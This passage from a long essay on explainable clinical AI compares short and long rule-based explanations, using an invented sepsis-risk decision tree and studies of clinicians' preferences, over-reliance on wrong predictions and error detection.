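Leave the invented tree aside and suppose that a hospital is choosing between two separate rules, both of which put the 71-year-old woman at high risk:

- respiratory rate above 24 and lactate above 2.0;
- respiratory rate above 24, lactate above 2.0, age above 65, systolic pressure below 100 and temperature above 38.

A doctor would probably object that the two-condition rule leaves out too much, including blood pressure and any sign of infection. A young woman having an asthma attack could meet both conditions, because the attack makes her breathe fast and salbutamol, a common treatment, can raise lactate. The doctor may well agree that she is in danger but still think the rule is a poor reason to believe it.

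The five-condition rule describes an older patient with what looks like a serious infection and failing circulation, a picture familiar to any hospital doctor. A clinician can still object that the rule excludes a woman of 64 with the same results, or that it requires a fever when some older patients with severe infections have a normal or low temperature. The longer rule gives clinicians more to question, but its familiarity may make them less inclined to do so.

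Neither impression tells her which rule predicts better. Suppose the hospital's invented records look like this:

| Past patients | Number | Deteriorated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met the two-condition rule | 100 | 58 | 58% |
| Of these, also met the other three conditions | 38 | 22 | 58% |
| Of these, failed at least one of the other three | 62 | 36 | 58% |

Among patients who breathe fast and have a high lactate, meeting all three extra conditions makes no difference to the risk. The conditions make the description more complete but add no evidence. The estimate for the longer rule is also less certain because it rests on fewer patients. Its plausible range is about 42% to 74%, compared with 48% to 68% for the shorter rule. In real data, low blood pressure would probably add a good deal of information, but a doctor cannot tell how much from how relevant it sounds.

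Very specific rules carry the same risk in a more extreme form. As Lavrač (1999), in *Selected techniques for data mining in medicine*, points out, a rule narrow enough to fit a single past patient can have a perfect record, while rules with few cases behind them have very high error rates on new patients. Some programs therefore use a cautious estimate of accuracy,

(*P* + 1) / (*P* + *N* + 2),

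where *P* is the number of past patients for whom the rule was right and *N* the number for whom it was wrong. One correct case then counts as 67% rather than 100%.

Readers can't see that correction in the wording of a rule. One of Lavrač's example rules diagnoses crystal-induced synovitis, the kind of joint inflammation that occurs in gout, in men over 46 with more than three painful joints and psoriasis. It reads like a textbook case, though a rheumatologist might hesitate at psoriasis, which has its own form of arthritis. The four conditions don't show how many patients the rule is based on.

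A doctor who accepts a rule because it makes a good story risks over-reliance, which means following a system's advice when it is wrong. For the 71-year-old woman, the display could add "58 of 100 past patients" to one rule and "22 of 38" to the other. In the film experiment, however, people shown such numbers responded to the percentage, not the number of cases.

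## Clinicians' ratings of short and long explanations

Most clinicians ask for short explanations when researchers give them the choice, although online workers did not find shorter rules more believable. The clearest figure comes from a July 2026 preprint, *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, in which Brown, Oguss and colleagues surveyed 39 nurses and physicians at two American university health systems. Asked whether a rule should appear with all its conditions or only the few most important ones, 32 of the 38 who answered chose the short list.

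Before answering, each clinician had assessed five synthetic patients whom a neural network rated at high risk of death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. For each patient, the clinicians saw three explanations in random order. An attribution explanation scored each feature's contribution to the prediction, a counterfactual explanation showed changes that would have lowered the risk, and a rule listed conditions that were enough to keep the prediction unchanged.

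With 38 answers, the share of similar clinicians who prefer a short list could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 93%. But a developer can't tell from these answers how far to shorten a rule. The rules had two to six conditions, 3.8 on average, and no clinician saw a shortened version of one. Each patient was paired with only one rule, so any difference in ratings between a two-condition rule and a six-condition rule could have been due to differences between the patients. Brown and colleagues did not randomise rule length or include it in their analysis.

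The study compared the three types of explanation. Clinicians rated their agreement with statements on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement).

| Measure | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features or conditions displayed | 5 to 7 | 3 to 5 | 2 to 6 |
| Understood the explanation (after each case) | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Understood this type in general (at the end) | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
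| Explanation improved understanding of the model (after each case) | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Explanation increased trust in the prediction (after each case) | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Positive and negative written comments | 15 and 5 | 4 and 15 | 5 and 12 |

The attribution explanations contained the most items on average, yet clinicians rated them the easiest to understand, so length was not the only thing that mattered to them, and perhaps not the main one. The attributions were shown as graphs of each measurement over time, with bars marking the moments that counted most, while the rule was a few lines of text. Nurses used to reading trends may have liked the graphs.

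The advantage was also small. After adjustment for the patient, the order of the explanations and the clinician's background, attribution explanations scored 0.22 points higher for understanding than rules did, equivalent to about one answer in five moving up by one step. When clinicians judged each type in general at the end, the gap almost disappeared.

These figures all measure opinions, which can hide errors, as they did among the lay readers in the heart-disease survey. One measure went beyond opinion by recording how clinicians revised their ranking of the five features they thought most important after each explanation. They changed 0.81 positions on average after an attribution explanation and 0.68 after a rule, so both types affected what they paid attention to. Because an expert had confirmed that all five patients looked like high-risk cases, these changes can't show whether clinicians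 would have noticed a wrong prediction.

Eighteen of the 39 clinicians wanted to see more than one type of explanation together, and 13 of those 18 included rules in the combination, so a preference for short lists doesn't necessarily mean a preference for little information.

### Paths compared with lists of factors

In *On the role of explanations in machine learning prediction of nonalcoholic steatohepatitis*, Babakov, Rezgova and colleagues (2025) trained a decision tree and a random forest to predict an inflammatory liver disease that doctors otherwise confirm by biopsy. Eleven practitioners, seven of them gastroenterologists, rated explanations of the predictions, comparing a plain list of factors with something closer to a real decision path.

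Paths in the tree could have up to ten conditions, so Babakov and colleagues shortened them for display. They merged repeated tests of a feature into one range. For example, two tests of HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, became "greater than 4% and less than 7%". They also left out features that contributed little to the prediction, and they didn't list a feature as raising the risk if the patient's value was normal. The forest's explanation listed the influential features and the patient's values for them, without thresholds.

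The practitioners rated whether each explanation made medical sense, increased their trust, was easy to understand, helped them judge the prediction and would influence their decisions about real patients. Their ratings of the tree and the forest did not differ significantly on any of these five criteria. Babakov and colleagues conclude that a developer may as well use the forest, which was more accurate (75% compared with 68%).

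The ratings don't fully support that claim. The study had only 10 sets of ratings for the tree and 14 for the forest, so it could have missed a moderate difference. Much of the screen was also the same in both versions, including a table of the patient's results and a chart of each feature's contribution. A doctor who relied on the table and chart would have had little reason to rate the two texts differently.

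None of the doctors asked about the tree's thresholds. Some were close to accepted limits, but those for platelets, total protein and the liver enzyme ALT made little medical sense. Babakov and colleagues suspect that the doctors read only the names of the features and whether each raised or lowered the risk. If so, a path that tests HbA1c twice would seem no longer to them than one that tests it once, and explanation size would measure the burden on them better than path length does. It would also mean that these doctors weren't doing consistency checks, which require the thresholds.

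The lack of objections is weak evidence, though, because the questionnaire didn't ask about individual thresholds. Researchers could test the idea by changing one threshold to an absurd value and counting how many doctors object.

The practitioners complained about the content of the short text. One didn't see why an explanation of low risk mentioned nonspecific abnormal results instead of the normal results that made the disease less likely. Another asked why albumin came first and LDL cholesterol third. Both comments are about the choice and order of items, so changing the list's length wouldn't necessarily have addressed them. The study could not test error detection because Babakov and colleagues chose cases that both models had classified correctly.

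For a master's thesis, *A mixed-methods investigation of clinician attitudes towards explainable AI*, Orłowska (2024) asked ten clinicians in Pavia, Italy, to rate explanations of a system that recommended hospital admission or discharge for patients with COVID-19. The clinicians found Shapley values, a common form of attribution explanation that lists each factor's contribution, the most comprehensible and helpful, and the least demanding. A small decision tree scored slightly lower and took more mental effort.

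Orłowska attributes the result to Shapley values being additive. A reader can take in one contribution at a time and still understand the others after missing one. In a tree, the meaning of a condition depends on the answers above it. This may explain why a tree feels harder than a list of the same length, but the study did not vary the length of either.

Preferences also differed between departments. Clinicians in infectious diseases preferred the Shapley values, while those in the emergency room liked both formats. Only ten people took part, so the difference could as easily come from a few individuals as from the kind of work each department does. Good ratings also didn't mean that clinicians used the explanations well, since they followed the system 86% of the time although it had classified only half of the cases correctly. In 2025, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues published a comparison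 of explanations for hospital admission. According to Brown and colleagues, it measured how much rules and attributions influenced clinicians, but not whether clinicians trusted or understood the model.

### Grouping many conditions into a few factors

Besides cutting items from a list, a developer can shorten it by combining related conditions under a clinical heading. *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models* (Umbrico, Bologna and colleagues, 2026) does this for a model that predicts arm swelling after radiotherapy for breast cancer. The model has 207 rules, with an average of 3.5 conditions each. Each rule is short, but several can apply to the same patient. If seven did, the clinician would have about 25 conditions to read.

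Many of the model's 79 inputs also record only part of a clinical fact. Smoking, for instance, is split across several inputs, such as "current smoker" and "former smoker". The researchers worked with clinical partners to group the inputs into 29 factors and gave each factor a relevance score. They then presented predictions for four patient profiles in three ways and asked 29 people to rate them on a five-point scale.

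| Display | Interpretability | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rules | 2.06 | 2.46 |
| Radar chart of factors | 3.45 | 3.33 |
| List of factors with percentages | 3.85 | 3.82 |

The two new displays, the chart and the list, both scored significantly higher than the raw rules, but the difference in interpretability between them could be due to chance. The gap between the rules and the list is far larger than any gap Brown and colleagues found between types of explanation.

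The participants were a mixture of AI experts and others, a category that could include health professionals, researchers and caregivers. Umbrico and colleagues collected no further information about them, so the preference cannot be attributed to clinicians. The displays also differed in grouping, weighting and visual form, as the researchers point out, so the preference cannot be attributed to brevity either. People may have preferred plain words such as "smoker" to the model's technical labels, however many items there were.

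The factors resemble the cognitive chunks in the alien experiments, but they use concepts clinicians already know. To test whether that helps, researchers would have to show the same rules once with the original inputs and once with the factor names, changing nothing else.

Readers also can't work out the prediction from the factor list. The list shows "body-mass index" with a percentage beside it, for example, but not which threshold the patient crossed, so they can't check that the stated risk follows. People rated the list as more interpretable, although it lets them check less than a rule does.

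The percentages need some care as well. In the published method, a factor's score is

1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ),

where *x* is the highest value, among the patient's rules that mention the factor, of

100 × (share of her rules that mention the factor) × (share of the rule's inputs that belong to it) × (the rule's share of total coverage).

Coverage is the number of past patients a rule fits. Suppose four rules with equal coverage apply to a patient, and each tests four inputs. If body-mass index appears once in every rule, its *x* is 6.25 and its score is 99.8%. If smoking appears once in only one rule, its *x* is 1.56 but its score is still 83%, so it would seem almost as important as body-mass index despite appearing in a quarter as many rules. Any factor that appears in a rule scores at least 50%.

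A preprint of the work, *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-Based Explanations Through Information Retrieval* (Umbrico, Coraci and colleagues, 2025), described a user study with the same three displays but a different formula, so the participants may have seen different percentages.

Umbrico and colleagues also tested whether their scores identify the inputs that affect the model's predictions. They replaced up to ten of a patient's highest-ranked inputs with values from other patients and measured how far the model's support for its original prediction fell. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average fall was 0.26 with their ranking and 0.04 with a random one, so their ranking does identify inputs the model relies on. But ranking inputs by how often they appeared in the patient's rules did better, at 0.30. The more elaborate weighting made the explanation slightly less faithful to the model,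 and we can't tell from the user study whether it made the list easier to read.

### Short first, with detail on request

Different clinicians may need explanations of different lengths. *Do Novice and Expert Users of Clinical Decision Support Tools Need Different Explanations?* (2020) concerns a smartphone app that recommends wound treatment from a photograph. Clinicians without specialist training provide most wound care and are often unsure what to do, despite the many guidelines. The researchers designed two versions of an explanation that traces the rules behind a recommendation, one "verbose" and one reduced to the "gist".

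For the invented tree, a verbose version might list all six conditions with the patient's values, while a gist version might read "older patient, breathing fast, with high lactate and low blood pressure". The study draws on fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological theory that people store the exact details and the general meaning of what they read, and that experts rely more on the meaning. According to earlier literature, only novices like explanations that trace rules. The researchers hypothesised that experts like them too, but prefer the gist version, while novices prefer the verbose one.

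This is the most direct comparison of more and less detail in a clinical rule explanation, but the prediction about what clinicians prefer is only a hypothesis. A preference for the gist also would not show that experts can check a recommendation with it. In the example above, the gist omits the lactate threshold, so an expert would have to trust that 2.1 counts as high.

A layered display avoids the need to choose one length. *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks for Increasing Model Trustworthiness* (Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues, 2020) presents one for a model that predicts coagulopathy, a failure of the blood to clot properly, in injured patients. The model is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which probabilities link one variable to the next. The Pavia clinicians found a network of this kind neither comprehensible nor helpful, which was a good reason to translate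 it into words.

Their explanation has three levels. The first lists the findings that changed the prediction most, grouped by whether they support it or count against it. In their example, the patient is 8.7 times as likely to develop coagulopathy as the average trauma patient. Five findings support this prediction, including blood in the chest and a very low level of consciousness, and three count against it, including a scan that found no free fluid in the abdomen. The second level adds that these findings affected the prediction through tissue injury and tissue perfusion (the blood supply to the tissues). The third describes how much each finding contributed to tissue injury and to perfusion.

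To choose the findings for the first level, the program removes one finding at a time and measures how far the prediction moves. Written out, the impact of a finding *e* is

*D*(prediction with all findings, prediction without *e*),

where *D* is a measure of the distance between two probability distributions. Suppose a patient's risk is 58% with all findings, 40% without her lactate and 57% without her temperature. Lactate would then come first, and temperature would probably disappear from the list. One weakness of this measure is that two findings with much the same information can both look unimportant, because each makes up for the loss of the other.

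Kyrimi and colleagues say the result is concise but "not necessarily the most complete". It still gives the reader more than a sufficient reason would, because it includes the findings that count against the prediction. Kyrimi and colleagues tested its effect on clinicians' trust only in what they call a small evaluation, so the design is more useful here as an example of layering than as evidence that it works.

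### Why physicians rejected simple rules

In *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*, Jung, Zerlik and colleagues (2026) showed four physicians at a German university hospital a mock-up of a system that recommends ventilator settings. One screen explained a recommendation with a short, simplified if-then rule. Three of the physicians agreed that it was easy to understand and the fourth gave no answer, but all four considered it unsuitable for clinical work.

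They objected that the rule would make the system look simpler than it was and create "false security", and that less experienced colleagues might learn unvalidated rules from it. A note explaining that the rules were only approximations would take up more space on the screen. The objections were so strong that Jung and colleagues did not show the rules to the four nurses they interviewed afterwards.

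The sample was small, with only four people from one research group. They had helped to develop the system, so they knew better than most users how much a simple rule would leave out. Prospective users had also chosen rules earlier, when they picked their favourites from 17 sketches of possible explanations. People may change their minds about a sketch they picked from a list once they look closely at the screen they would have to work with.

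Still, the objection is reasonable and doesn't contradict the wish for short lists. The same physicians were happy with a chart of the seven most important features and preferred it to a chart of all the features. Readers expect a chart of the "most important" features to leave some out, but an if-then rule appears to be complete.

In the invented tree, a display could correctly name a respiratory rate of 26 and a lactate of 3.1 as two important reasons for the 71-year-old woman's "high risk" result. But the rule "If the respiratory rate is above 24 and lactate is above 2.0, high risk" would be wrong, because the 71-year-old man with a systolic pressure of 110 meets both conditions and is at low risk. A nurse who learned that rule from the display would wrongly judge him to be at high risk.

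Brown and colleagues' rules have the same limitation. Their example has four conditions: a lactate above 1.4 about 20 hours after admission and, about five hours later, more than 21% oxygen, a respiratory rate above 20 and a heart rate above 92. Ordinary air contains about 21% oxygen, so the second condition means only that the patient was receiving extra oxygen. When all four conditions hold, the patient would probably stay in the highest-risk 5% even if her other values changed. The first two conditions alone would describe many patients who need a little oxygen and are in no particular danger.

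Developers who give clinicians a short list should therefore present it as a list of reasons. For the 71-year-old woman, the display might read "High risk. Main reasons: respiratory rate 26, lactate 3.1. Two further conditions also had to hold", with a link to those conditions. The link can lead to a complete sufficient reason if the tree itself makes the prediction, but for a neural network it could lead only to another approximation, which is what worried the ventilation physicians.

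However, the physicians chose the most detailed of three versions of the screen listing the data behind a recommendation. It gave every value and the time of its measurement, and they wanted to decide for themselves whether a value was out of date. The nurses, who all had at least nine years in intensive care, chose the most concise version, which only marked each value as available or missing. Two of them wrote that there was too much information.

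On one point, the nurses asked for more detail than the physicians did. If the system warned of an unusual input, they wanted to see the exact value, go straight to the raw data and correct any mistake. Both groups were prepared to read details that would help them find a false input, such as the swapped lactate. For this reason, and because the nurses were new to the project, their responses don't show that physicians need detail and nurses don't.

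## Experiments with wrong predictions

Clinicians may overlook a false input even when they ask for details that could reveal it. To find out whether clinicians catch mistakes, researchers have to show them some wrong predictions and record what they do.

### Fuller explanations of wrong diagnoses

Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan (2015), in *The Role of Explanations on Trust and Reliance*, ran an experiment with wrong predictions using a mock-up of a system that helps primary care clinicians diagnose dizziness and other balance disorders. They report results for seven clinicians, although they give the number as eight in the text. The participants had 6.5 years of experience on average and no specialist knowledge of balance disorders.

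Six of the seven clinicians worked through eight invented patients each, and the seventh had time for only four. They received each patient's history, symptoms and four examination results on slips of paper, typed them in, and accepted or rejected the diagnosis the system displayed. Four of the eight diagnoses were wrong, but each shared some symptoms or examination results with the right one. The clinicians knew the system could make mistakes.

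Four clinicians saw a fuller explanation, which listed all the facts associated with the diagnosis from the history, symptoms and examinations. The other three saw only the examination results.

| Result | Fuller explanation | Sparser explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses accepted | 11 of 15 | 7 of 12 |
| Correct diagnoses rejected | 1 of 13 | 3 of 12 |
| Right decisions overall | 16 of 28 | 14 of 24 |
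| Clinicians whose trust rose | 3 of 4 | 1 of 3 |

Clinicians with the fuller explanation accepted more diagnoses of both kinds, but they were hardly better at telling right from wrong. One way to measure that ability is

share of correct diagnoses accepted − share of wrong diagnoses accepted.

Someone who accepts every prediction or rejects every prediction scores zero. The group with fuller explanations scored 19 percentage points, and the other group scored 17.

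Whether accepting advice more readily does harm depends on how often the system is right. If it were right 90% of the time and clinicians accepted diagnoses at the same rates, 86% of decisions would be right with the fuller explanation and 72% with the sparser one. If it were right only 30% of the time, the figures would be 46% and 52%. Even with the more accurate system, clinicians would accept 73% of its wrong diagnoses with the fuller explanation and 58% with the sparser one.

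These rates come from very few people. One clinician in each group accepted all eight diagnoses. If the explanations had made no difference, chance would produce a gap in wrong acceptances this large, in the same direction, about a third of the time. Bussone and colleagues describe the study as exploratory and ran no statistical tests.

The two explanations differed in content as well as length. Clinicians who saw only examination results assumed that the system ignored symptoms and history. "It only says exams, so it does lower my confidence," one said. A list of the same length that mixed symptoms, history and examinations might not have had this effect.

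The researchers had written the diagnoses in advance without using an algorithm, but the clinicians with the fuller version inferred a lot from it about how the system worked. One took the list as proof that the system was matching the patient to medical knowledge, and another thought the system reasoned as doctors do. A third complained that the list only repeated what the patient had already said. This clinician rejected three of the four wrong diagnoses, more than anyone else in the group.

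A decision path could mislead a nurse in a similar way, because it also consists largely of facts she already has. If she confirms all six conditions for the 71-year-old woman, she knows that the tree used the values in the chart, but not whether those values justify calling the patient high risk.

Each diagnosis also came with a percentage showing how certain the system was. Clinicians accepted 21 of 26 diagnoses when the percentage was above 75%, and 18 of 26 when it was below 30%. Four of the seven clinicians made comments showing they didn't understand the percentage. Displaying a percentage may therefore do little to make clinicians more cautious unless the screen also explains what it means.

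### A visible model and unusual cases

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) studied the size of a model separately from whether people could see how it worked. The 3,800 participants in its four experiments were laypeople estimating apartment prices, not clinicians. The model was linear, not rule-based. It multiplied each feature by a fixed weight and added the results.

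One version of the model used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and the other used eight. Some participants could see the model's weights, while others saw it as a black box. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted price, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people trained on ten apartments and then assessed twelve more. About a fifth of them had no model. The rest guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high. People who noticed the mistake should have given estimates well below the prediction.

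Participants were best at simulating the two-feature model with visible weights. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than those of the eight-feature black box, although following them more closely would have made their own predictions more accurate. On the two unusual apartments, people who could see the weights were less likely to correct the model's mistake than people who couldn't.

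Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people paid so much attention to the weights that they overlooked the odd layout. Two later experiments support this. In one, participants estimated the price before they saw the model, and those with visible weights then corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the other, some participants saw a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of visible weights almost disappeared.

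The evidence about length is weaker. In an unplanned reanalysis of their first two experiments, the researchers found that people who saw the eight-feature model with its weights did worst at simulating the model, following it and making accurate estimates of their own. Using eight weights also requires multiplication and addition, while checking eight conditions requires only comparisons, so a decision path may have to be longer before it overloads anyone.

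Still, a nurse could run into the same problem with a decision path. She might check six thresholds against the chart as accurately as most people checked consistency in the alien experiments, and never ask whether the patient looks ill. The apartment experiments suggest two easy remedies that don't change the path: asking the nurse for her own assessment first, and adding a short note when a patient has an unusual combination of findings.

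### Brief explanations of wrong prescriptions

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) reports the most informative experiment with clinicians. The researchers recruited 220 American clinicians who had experience prescribing antidepressants, 195 of them psychiatrists. Each clinician chose antidepressants for patients in 17 invented cases. Five cases had no advice, and twelve included a recommendation supposedly made by a machine-learning model. The researchers had made eight of the recommendations good and four poor. One poor recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease due to high blood pressure, for whom guidelines favour other drugs.

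Five specialists rated every drug for every patient as a poor choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the best (1), and a clinician's accuracy was the average rating of the drugs they chose. Accuracy averaged 0.357 without advice, and with advice it depended on both the recommendation and the explanation.

| Explanation | Good recommendation | Poor recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Empty statement that the advice used diagnostic codes | 0.357 | 0.311 |
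| Four facts from the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules relevant to the patient | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Poor recommendations lowered accuracy overall. Among the four explanations, only the list of four facts led to significantly lower scores than no advice. Jacobs and colleagues point out that this list contained less information than the prescribing rules and conclude that less information is not always better. This seems to contradict the balance-disorder study, in which clinicians given the sparser explanation accepted fewer wrong diagnoses.

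But a lack of information cannot be the whole reason. The scores for the empty statement, which contained no information about the patient, and for no explanation were both higher than the score for the four facts. The difference between the scores for the four facts and the prescribing rules could also be due to chance, since their plausible ranges overlap (0.214 to 0.310 and 0.277 to 0.376).

The content of the extra information may matter more than the amount. The prescribing rules gave reasons for avoiding a drug as well as for choosing one, so a clinician could use them to argue against the recommendation. A list of facts that contributed to a recommendation can only support it. Both lists in the balance-disorder study had this weakness, and some of the clinicians asked for signs that counted against the diagnosis or for other diagnoses to compare it with.

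By this reasoning, the most useful conditions on a decision path are those that conflict with its prediction. The 71-year-old man with a systolic pressure of 110 has two such conditions on his path to "low risk", his fast breathing and his high lactate. The woman's path to "high risk" has none, because the invented tree predicts high risk only for patients who meet all the conditions for it.

The clinicians' confidence was not a useful sign of their mistakes. On a five-point scale, it averaged 3.67 without advice, 3.65 with good recommendations and 3.62 with poor ones. Clinicians who described themselves as extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not familiar with it at all. Two thirds of the recommendations were good, so clinicians who rejected nearly all of them rejected most of the good ones too. Greater familiarity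 was associated with slightly lower accuracy, although clinicians who knew more about machine learning tended to rate the recommendations as more helpful.

Jacobs and colleagues also told participants that each recommendation came from a different model, so participants could not learn how reliable any one model was. Clinicians who use one model every day might learn when to doubt it, or might stop checking it because it is usually right.

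### How far explanations move people towards advice

Recording only whether clinicians accept or reject advice misses small changes in their opinion. *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking* (Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues, 2022) measured such changes in 28 health workers, including 20 nurses and 5 doctors. Participants read a patient's past diagnoses, estimated the chance of a heart attack in the near future, saw a system's prediction, and estimated again. They did this for two similar patients, once with an explanation and once without. The explanation marked the past diagnoses that had influenced the prediction and named missing ones that would have changed it.

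The measure was

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|.

The system predicted a heart attack for both patients, which counted as advice of 100%. A nurse who moved from an estimate of 50% to 65.5% would have given that advice a weight of 0.31, which was the median with an explanation. Without an explanation, the median was zero, so at least half of the participants didn't change their estimate.

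Yet participants rated their trust in the two versions about the same, and most were dissatisfied with the explanation. One doctor found that the extra information took a long time to interpret and made the decision harder. An explanation can apparently change people's estimates even if they dislike it, so a hospital can't rely on complaints to tell whether a display influences its staff too much.

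Panigutti and colleagues used only patients for whom the prediction was correct, so participants improved by moving towards it. The experiment therefore couldn't test whether they would also have moved towards a wrong prediction.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) did include wrong predictions. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department. In one of the study's two experiments, 623 laypeople judged whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Wrong predictions lowered their accuracy by 14.6 percentage points when they saw only the prediction and its confidence level, and by 21.1 points when they also saw an explanation written by a language model. Correct predictions raised their accuracy by 8.6 points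 without the explanation and by 13.4 points with it. As in the balance-disorder study, people followed the advice more whether it was right or wrong.

In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians diagnosed a wider range of skin diseases, and wrong predictions hardly affected their accuracy. Xu and colleagues attribute this to medical expertise. However, the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time before they saw a prediction, so there were few correct answers that a wrong prediction could change. The result doesn't show that physicians would resist a wrong prediction in a task they normally do well.

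Physicians were also susceptible to written explanations. When they saw the advice before making their own diagnosis, the share who were right only when the system was right rose by 19 points with written explanations, the largest increase for any format. The order of advice and diagnosis made no significant difference to their final accuracy.

Another 2026 experiment casts further doubt on whether medical training protects people from wrong advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions with help from a language model. The invitation didn't tell them that some of the model's answers or citations were wrong. The model's help made them more accurate but also led to false reliance. The researchers left out questions for which the model cited more than five passages, because participants would have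 had too much to read. The experiment therefore can't show how physicians respond to explanations too long for them to check in the time they have.

### Which errors a longer path could expose

A prediction for the 71-year-old woman could be wrong because an input is false, the tree contains a medically wrong rule, or no condition covers an important fact. A longer path helps more with some of these errors than with others.

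In the first case, the input is false because the lactate of 3.1 belongs to the patient in the next bed. Lactate is one of the four conditions in the sufficient reason for the prediction. If it weren't, the other conditions would guarantee the class, and correcting the lactate would not change it. So whenever correcting a single value would change the class, that value must appear in the sufficient reason. If correcting several false values together would change the class, at least one of them must appear.

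Therefore, if a single false value caused the wrong classification, removing redundant conditions from the display never hides that value, whereas a list of "main reasons" might. If the list gave only the woman's respiratory rate and lactate, nothing would prompt a nurse to check her systolic pressure of 92, although a mistake in it could also have changed the result.

A clinician can see a false value without suspecting it, and a longer path could make it harder to suspect. A lactate of 3.1 might look odd on its own, but beside fast breathing, low blood pressure and a fever, it fits a serious infection. The temperature condition doesn't affect the class, but it makes the false lactate more believable. A nurse would probably learn more from the time and source of each value than from another condition, since she might know that nobody took blood from this patient at 6 a.m.

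A longer path can be more useful when the rule itself is wrong. Suppose a woman of 60 has the same results as the woman of 71. The invented tree puts her at low risk because she is not above 65, which is poor medicine, since being 60 doesn't protect anyone with a pressure of 92 and a lactate of 3.1. (A well-known pneumonia model made a similar mistake when it treated asthma as a sign of lower risk.) Her path has only two conditions:

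- respiratory rate above 20;
- age not above 65.

A busy doctor might accept this, because nothing on the path shows how ill the patient is. If the developer moves the age test to the end, the tree still puts every patient in the same class, but the path to "low risk" becomes longer:

- respiratory rate above 24;
- lactate above 2.0;
- systolic pressure below 100;
- age not above 65.

Three alarming findings now lead to "low risk", which makes the mistake much easier to see. The sufficient reason, "age not above 65", also exposes the bad rule, but only to a reader who asks whether age alone should determine the prediction. The two-condition path may be the worst of the three displays because its respiratory condition makes the prediction appear to account for her illness.

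This advantage depends on readers taking the conflicting conditions seriously. Many lay readers in the heart-disease survey left out such findings. Clinicians may do better, because a high lactate in a low-risk patient conflicts with what they know, but no experiment described here tested this.

A bad rule can also be harder to spot when it is longer. If the added conditions agree with the prediction, a doctor must read more before reaching the wrong condition, and the plausible ones around it may make her less critical. Pazzani and colleagues found a larger share of medically odd conditions in longer lists, so a longer list can contain more mistakes as well as more clues.

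A path can't show a fact that the tree never tests. A nurse reading the 71-year-old man's full path might ask whether a drug is keeping his blood pressure up, but she can't tell from the path whether the tree accounts for the drug, because in a larger tree another branch might test for it. To find out, she needs a list of all the features in the model. For the invented tree, the list would be short and the same for every patient: "This model uses only respiratory rate, age, lactate, systolic pressure and temperature."

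People may miss what a model leaves out even when they can see a complete list of what it uses. In the apartment experiments, the two-feature model ignored the number of bedrooms, which was shown on the screen. Anyone who saw the model's weights could have worked out that it ignored bedrooms. Yet people who saw the weights were less likely than those who didn't to correct the price of an apartment with too few bedrooms for its bathrooms. Rudin is right that a transparent model lets people see what it leaves out, but they also have to think to check.

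The experiments cover only some of these errors. The false diagnoses and poor prescriptions were wrong conclusions from correct facts. The apartment model failed on unusual combinations of features. None of the experiments gave participants a false input, so they don't show how often clinicians would catch the swapped lactate with any kind of explanation.

### What a direct test would require

None of these experiments randomly assigned clinicians to short or long decision paths and then counted the errors they caught. Bussone and colleagues came closest, but their lists had no thresholds and differed in content. A direct test would use the same tree and patients for two groups of clinicians, one seeing the full path and the other seeing only the sufficient reason. The predictions would then be identical, and only the redundant conditions would differ.

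The experiment would have to include patients with correct predictions as well as patients with wrong ones. Otherwise, a display that made clinicians reject every prediction would appear to work perfectly. The researchers would also need to ask why a clinician rejected a prediction, because a clinician might object to the age threshold without noticing the swapped lactate value. Participants should have to look up the values in a realistic chart, since the details that reveal a false input are often in the chart but not on the decision path.

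Such a trial would need far more people than most studies of clinicians have had. Suppose one group catches 60% of wrong predictions and the other 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of judgements of wrong predictions needed in each group is about

7.85 × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 353.

If each clinician judged four wrong predictions and all judgements were independent, a trial would need 89 clinicians in each group. Some people are more careful than others, though, so one person's answers will be correlated, and a modest correlation of 0.2 raises the number to about 140 per group. The balance-disorder study had 27 judgements of wrong diagnoses in total. Jacobs and colleagues recruited 240 clinicians online in two days, so a trial of this size is feasible, at least with invented patients.

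## Evidence from clinical practice

Until someone runs such a trial, evidence from practice has to come from a few rule-based systems that doctors have reviewed, memorised or consulted. None offers a clean comparison between short and long paths, because their developers weren't studying length. Their histories do show how one serious error was discovered and what people did with the rules.

### The rule that asthma lowers risk

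In the mid-1990s, an American research project tried to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. The researchers trained neural networks, logistic regression, a rule learner and several other kinds of model to predict which patients would die. On one of the project's datasets, the rule learner produced a rule with a single condition, which assigned a lower risk of death to patients with a history of asthma. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) made this rule widely known.

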